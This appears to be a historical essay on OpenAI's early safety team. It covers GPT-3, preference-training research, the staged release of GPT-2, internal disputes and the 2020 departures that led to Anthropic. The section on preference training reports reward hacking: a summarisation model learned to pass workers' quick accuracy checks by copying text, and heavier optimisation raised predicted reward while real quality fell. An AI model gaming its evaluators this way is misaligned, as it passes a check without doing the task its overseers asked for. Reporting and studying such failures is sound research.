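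GPT-2 and GPT-3 had similar designs but very different sizes. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion among researchers. One participant in the discussion compared such models to particle accelerators because they need many people with different expertise, including people who look for bias, misuse and safety problems.

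In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. They gave it an instruction, usually with zero to 100 worked examples, without changing its parameters. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of the best models that were trained specifically for the task and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. On CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage, GPT-3 scored 85 out of 100 with several examples, compared with 55 for GPT-2.

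GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and on ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another. The researchers warned that some test questions might have appeared in its training text, but found that this made little difference to most results. For most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with size across eight models, and larger models usually gained more from examples. The researchers had reason to expect this from the scaling laws.

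People from the safety side had a large part in GPT-3. Tom Brown, who had worked on the preference experiments with Atari games and robots, was the first of the paper's 31 authors. Amodei, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark were also authors, as were Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu, who both trained language models on human preferences. Christiano, Irving and Olah were not.

### Preference training for language

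In 2019 the team first applied the reward-model method from its robot and Atari experiments to a large language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Paid workers supplied the judgements by picking the best of four continuations of a text.

Chasing the reward alone would have ruined the model's English. In a test without any safeguard, a model trained to sound positive wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

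R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for a response y to a prompt x, ρ is the probability that the original model would give that response, and π is the probability that the model in training gives it. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the value for news summaries, that response loses 0.23 points. The model can still change its behaviour, but only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty also keeps the model's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. The average of the logarithm over the model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

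The method needed little feedback for simple matters of style. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, workers preferred its positive continuations to the original model's 88% of the time and its vivid descriptions 86% of the time.

Summarization went less well. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two collections of text, Reddit posts and news articles. Workers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which worried the researchers more than it pleased them. The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% from news articles. Workers liked its summaries slightly less than those from a program that copied the first three sentences.

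The instructions had told workers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copying. If so, the model had learned to pass this quick check, much as the robot hand had learned to look as if it was grasping.

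During one run, a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model went on writing natural language. Workers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving workers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory staff can pull to stop a production line.

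Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using smaller versions of GPT-3 and more careful supervision. They collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches, which gave them time to check quality. They also trained the workers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their judgements. The workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

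People preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65%, even after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. This is strong evidence that preference training gives people more of what they ask for, at least on a task they can judge easily.

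The experiment also showed why the penalty matters. The summaries improved with light training against an early reward model, but with heavier training the predicted reward kept rising while people's real preferences fell, until the reward model tended to favour the summaries that people liked less. The method also required a lot of computing and human work. Training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and the comparisons took people thousands of hours.

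### Should safety researchers advance capabilities?

Christiano argued for working with the strongest models in a 2020 recruitment post, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. He considered GPT-3 similar enough to a possible AGI that his team could study central alignment problems "without relying on conjecture or speculative analogies". The team could develop an idea into a working product and learn from what went wrong. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to care about the results, because customers wanted a model that tried to help them rather than one that predicted the next word on a web page.

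Others thought this work helped start the race that safety researchers feared. An OpenAI employee wrote in 2022, in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, that releasing GPT-3 and selling access to it had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". The employee did not think OpenAI had predicted this, and thought doing so would have been hard, but not impossible. In March 2026 the employee withdrew many of the post's opinions and warned that OpenAI's leaders tended to make misleading statements, so the milder parts of the post deserve some caution.

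Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, that scaling laws, code generation and preference training all began as safety projects and together brought OpenAI commercial success. Many safety-minded people came to feel that Altman had co-opted their work. Hao describes Amodei's position as speeding up AI's development while holding back its adoption. That position depends on separating the two, which is difficult once a laboratory has published its results and competitors can see what scale achieves.

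The researchers had expected the benefits to capabilities. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning from people's preferences in language was important for both capabilities and safety. Stiennon and colleagues warned that the same technique could make models more persuasive and manipulative.

Some critics also doubted the safety benefit. Christiano reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the summarisation work relevant to real alignment problems but still thought the team "pretty doomed". In Christiano's words, Yudkowsky believed they were "just shuffling around the most important difficulties" into the vague part of the plan. Christiano disagreed and thought the approach might work. His team already spent most of its time on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, such as summarising texts longer than the workers had time to read,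 and used weaker models to help supervise stronger ones.

The argument about testing is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but a weaker one for them to build the largest model in the world. The largest models in the summarisation experiments had about 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of GPT-3. The argument still has some force, because those models were much larger than GPT-2, both the summaries and the reward models improved with scale, and some problems may appear only in the largest systems. Radford and Sutskever would probably have continued the GPT series without the safety team, though perhaps more slowly. How much the team accelerated the race depends on how much slower they would have been, which nobody has measured.

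### The safety teams in 2020

By 2020 OpenAI's safety researchers worked in several groups. Reflection, led by Christiano, was the main alignment group and had seven members: Christiano, Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss. Christiano's recruitment post says the team planned to hire one or two more. About 60% of the team's effort went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate, 20% into applying basic alignment methods to OpenAI's commercial models, and 20% into conceptual research and debates between people. About 70 other people supplied answers and judgements for the team's training runs.

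Olah led a separate interpretability team, and Clark was in charge of policy. Daniela Amodei managed engineers and recruiting before she became vice president of safety and policy. It is unclear how she and her brother divided responsibility for safety, since his CV also lists several safety teams he led.

Hao writes of a "Safety clan" at OpenAI. In a summary of her book *Empire of AI*, expanding.mind describes three clans that fought for control: Exploratory Research under Sutskever, Safety under Amodei, and Startup under Brockman. Other accounts partly support this. According to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting, the Amodeis had formed an inner circle with private Slack channels by 2020. A former colleague recalled that Dario would declare something the morally right thing to do for safety's sake, which annoyed people on other teams because it ended the argument. Hagey and Jin also describe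 a clique around him that colleagues called "the pandas".

Hao's clans seem to describe the loyalties of OpenAI's leaders better than its research teams. Sutskever and Amodei set the direction of research together, and both co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Radford worked on those models and on both papers about preference training. Members of Reflection helped build GPT-3, and the scaling laws served both Amodei's theory and the company's plans. Not all the safety researchers followed Amodei. According to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, written by an employee, none of Reflection's seven members was working at Anthropic in 2022.

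## The team's influence on company decisions, and the departures, 2017–2021

The rival camps of 2020 grew out of arguments that began in 2017, when OpenAI was short of money. Outsiders learned about most of these arguments in 2026, from the Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima reprinted, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, a profile of Amodei in The Information, and Roose's article in The Atlantic. Roose obtained internal emails and chat logs, but much of the reporting depends on the memories of people who had taken a side.

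### The dismissals and the "countries plan"

In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main financial backer, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's contributions. According to To Vima, between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues lose their jobs one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

That autumn he hired Page Hedley as an adviser on ethics and policy. Hedley gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how a nonprofit lab could coordinate the AI companies, and eventually bring them together with the US government, to get something like international control of advanced AI. Brockman took from this the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid destabilising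 the world order. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

Accounts of this "countries plan" differ. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* describes The New Yorker's version, in which OpenAI would have raised money by making rival governments, including China's and Russia's, compete for its technology, perhaps in a bidding war. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Hedley told The New Yorker that nobody disputed how destructive the technology might be, and summed up the proposal as "what if we sold it to Putin?" Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called the proposal a prisoner's dilemma.

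Five people gave Roose a similar account, according to 龙's summary. They told him that Brockman and Sutskever had devised an auction of rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it now and use the money for research. According to another summary of Roose's article, 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), OpenAI's leaders first imagined a consortium of countries that would build AGI together and share the proceeds and risks. The plan later became a contest among countries to pay for priority access.

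In December 2017, Amodei objected to the plan in an email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. He wrote that it would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

Brockman has since said he was not serious about the idea. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country, and it called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous". The email is the best evidence against this denial because Amodei wrote it at the time, long before OpenAI and Anthropic were rivals. It shows that he took the plan seriously enough to argue against it, but not how seriously Brockman took it. Two people could also have honestly disagreed about whether early talk of a consortium meant international cooperation or an auction.

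In 2018 Amodei proposed requiring companies and governments that wanted access to AGI from OpenAI's commercial arm to respect democracy and human rights. Other executives replied that OpenAI was in no position to judge whether they did, and the proposal failed. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile in The Information by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, describes the episode. The profile appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

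### Altman's promises and Amodei's notes

Musk left the board in February 2018 and Altman took over leadership. Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the dismissals. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Soon afterwards, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. To Vima reports that Amodei felt the two promises conflicted. They didn't quite contradict each other, since Altman could run the company while Brockman and Sutskever held the power to remove him, but Amodei had good reason to think he had been told only part of the arrangement.

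Amodei began to record occasions when he believed Altman had misled him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz drew on these notes and on memos by Sutskever, and called the collected documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". In one note, which Tech Brew quotes, Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

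Notes like these are better evidence than memories recounted years later, at least of what Amodei believed and when. But he was collecting examples for a conclusion he had already begun to draw, and people who do that tend to leave out the times the other person kept his word.

### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, Clark said the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" and attached the full text (Clark 2018). Amodei had a large part in writing the Charter. To Vima reports that he was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to it, discussed it on a podcast.

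The best-known passage is the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race that left no time for safety precautions, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

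The clause left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, so no outsider could enforce it. It was also in tension with the Charter's statement that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That statement was close to Amodei's own view of why safety researchers should build large models. A lab that followed both passages would try to lead in capabilities but stop competing if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first.

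In March 2019, when OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, it repeated the promise in stronger terms, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got a reduced payout or nothing.

### The Microsoft investment

Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. Amodei wanted the contract to state that Microsoft could not block OpenAI from merging with another lab, because an acquisition was the most likely way to carry out the merge-and-assist clause. If Microsoft had a veto, OpenAI could still stop competing and share its research, but it would need Microsoft's consent to merge, and Microsoft stood to lose money from a merger.

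In The New Yorker's version, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of demands and later found a provision in the contract that let Microsoft veto a merger. In The Atlantic's version, Altman told him that Microsoft had refused the guarantee. According to 龙, Amodei was convinced that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied to him. In 凤凰网's summary of the same article, Altman promised to deal with the demand, failed to get it into the contract, and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

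The versions may describe different stages of one negotiation. They agree that Amodei asked for protection and didn't get it, which is what matters for the Charter. They disagree on whether he learned this from Altman or from reading the contract. That bears on the charge of lying, because leaving Amodei to find out from the contract would mean Altman had hidden the outcome rather than admitted it.

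A former OpenAI executive told The Information that the safety team worried in 2019 that GPT-3, which was still unfinished, might already amount to AGI, and that this delayed Microsoft's investment by several months. The delay irritated colleagues who were waiting to start a commercial business, and the executive compared the team to a priesthood, in 凤凰网's translation. This account has thin support because it relies on one unnamed person. If it is true, the team was badly wrong about GPT-3, although the delay was minor compared with the mistake it was meant to prevent.

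OpenAI's April 2026 principles no longer include the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The safety side had more success with GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest version and held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. Seven people wrote the announcement, including both Amodeis, Clark and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, along with Radford, Wu and Sutskever. OpenAI cited its Charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

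Amodei worried about more than spam. He said on a podcast in 2023 that GPT-2 had alarmed him because it seemed able to reason about almost anything and would keep improving with more data and computing power. He said he hadn't known at the time whether he was crazy or prescient. Some colleagues saw only a primitive model that made a lot of mistakes.

OpenAI released larger versions over nine months:

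| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outside researchers early access. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72. Releasing the full model therefore added little to the danger of fake news. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

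Many machine-learning researchers disliked the approach. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Others pointed out that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's warnings without the model. OpenAI also couldn't stop others from reproducing it. In August 2019, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

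In a March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI presented its handling of GPT-2 as excessively cautious, the product of an outdated view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. It now believed in "iterative deployment", releasing a series of systems and learning from each. Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, objected that GPT-2's release was an early case of iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who urged caution.

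Brundage is right about the steps. The absence of harm doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage, and OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February. The release did give OpenAI practice in delaying a model when delay cost it almost nothing commercially.

### Secrecy and GPT-3's customers

Amodei had been pressing for more secrecy since 2018, when he started asking OpenAI to check papers for "information hazards" before publication. An information hazard is a finding that can do harm just by becoming widely known, for example by alerting a rival country to a big advance in AI. He also feared that foreign states would hack OpenAI. According to The Information, he often wrote memos at home on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

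OpenAI's staff normally shared their work in company-wide Slack channels and a single codebase that everyone could read. Two people told The Information that Amodei's safety team, and later the team that built GPT-3, kept many of their channels and much of their code private. This strained relations with people outside his circle, according to 凤凰网's translation. The secrecy was uneven, since Amodei's colleagues published the scaling laws in January 2020, and few findings could have been more useful to a competitor trying to build a better model.

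In 2020 Amodei had the opposite complaint, that Altman was keeping information from him. OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with outside customers, and Amodei, worried about misuse, asked Altman which customers it had approved. Altman sent a list, but Amodei says he later found a longer one that Altman had never mentioned. According to 凤凰网, he suspected that managers had bypassed the review process to speed up sales. The longer list could also have been a later version of the first. The summaries of Roose's article don't include an explanation from Altman.

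Altman also met the rapper Kanye West that year and offered him early access to GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy, and Clark stopped the offer because he thought it was too risky. The policy staff could therefore still block individual customers, but they did so by objecting case by case.

### The quarrels of 2020 and the exit

Amodei had been thinking about leaving since at least 2019. He told colleagues in an email that year that commercial pressure might undo OpenAI's progress on safety, and he considered moving to DeepMind. Kaplan suggested that they start their own company instead.

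Amodei's promotion to vice president in late 2019 eased tensions only briefly. A few months later, according to To Vima, Altman called him and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela brought the executive in, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

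By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who had read the review in advance, called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

Late in the year, a group around Amodei made plans in a private Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Roose reports that he also demanded that the safety team be able to veto new products. 龙 writes that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman to compromise.

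When that failed, the group hired lawyers and negotiated what they called "the divorce", with Daniela leading their side. Under the agreement, they could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks but not for a year after that, and they could take some internal research documents. Each side also promised not to disparage the other, which may help explain why so few details came out in the first years.

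Amodei announced the departures at an online staff meeting in December 2020. Seven people resigned: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Olah. Clark had just typed "I love you all" into the chat when OpenAI cut off their access and locked their laptops. OpenAI made Amodei's exit public on 29 December, saying that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. To Vima reports nearly a dozen departures besides the two Amodeis. This higher count probably includes people who left during the recruitment period.

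### Why they left

Safety is the most common explanation for the departures, and both the demand for a veto over products and the 2017 email support it. But OpenAI's safety researchers did not all agree, and most of Christiano's alignment team stayed for the time being, so concern about safety alone didn't decide who left.

OpenAI's commercial direction does not fully explain the departures. In a memo from his final weeks there, Amodei contrasted "market companies" such as OpenAI, which expected to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which would study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, so he objected to the balance rather than to selling products. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left over the Microsoft deal or because he opposed commercialising GPT-3.

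In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, Amodei gave distrust and dishonesty as his reasons for leaving. A person who often spoke to Anthropic's founders at the time told The Information that opposition to Altman united them. The notes, the conflicting promises and the customer list also suggest that distrust was a reason for the departures, though almost all of this evidence comes from Amodei's side.

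Power and credit mattered too. Amodei was angry in 2018 when he learned that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and he felt that Altman played down his contributions. Amodei also kept Brockman off the language project and asked to report to the board instead of to Altman. Some OpenAI employees say the Amodeis were hungry for power and used safety as a moral cover for it.

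These motives are hard to separate, because someone who distrusts a company's leader and believes the company is about to build the most dangerous technology in history will want power over the company for safety reasons. Distrust best explains when the group left and who was in it. Amodei had tolerated OpenAI's commercial plans for almost two years, and he left once he had concluded that he could not rely on any promise from Altman. His demand to report to the board fits this reading, since he would no longer have had to depend on Altman's word.

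### What remained

Within a few weeks, OpenAI lost its heads of research, policy and interpretability, and the main researchers behind the scaling laws. Mira Murati, who had overseen the launch of GPT-3 as a product, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Research and sales now had the same boss, roughly the arrangement Amodei's veto would have guarded against.

Christiano also left, in early 2021. He wanted to work on more theoretical questions and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, rather than join Anthropic. Jan Leike, his co-author on the backflip experiments, came from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead alignment, so the team's work on human preferences continued with little interruption. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu, Leike, Lowe and colleagues published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a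 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

OpenAI halted most of its interpretability work after Olah left, though the colleagues who stayed finished some studies, including one in March 2021 of neurons that respond to both pictures of a thing and its written name.

The team's link to the board also ended in 2021, when Karnofsky, whose wife was by then a co-founder of a competitor, gave up his seat. In September 2026, Christiano was appointed to the OpenAI Foundation's board, becoming the first member of Amodei's original team to help oversee the company.
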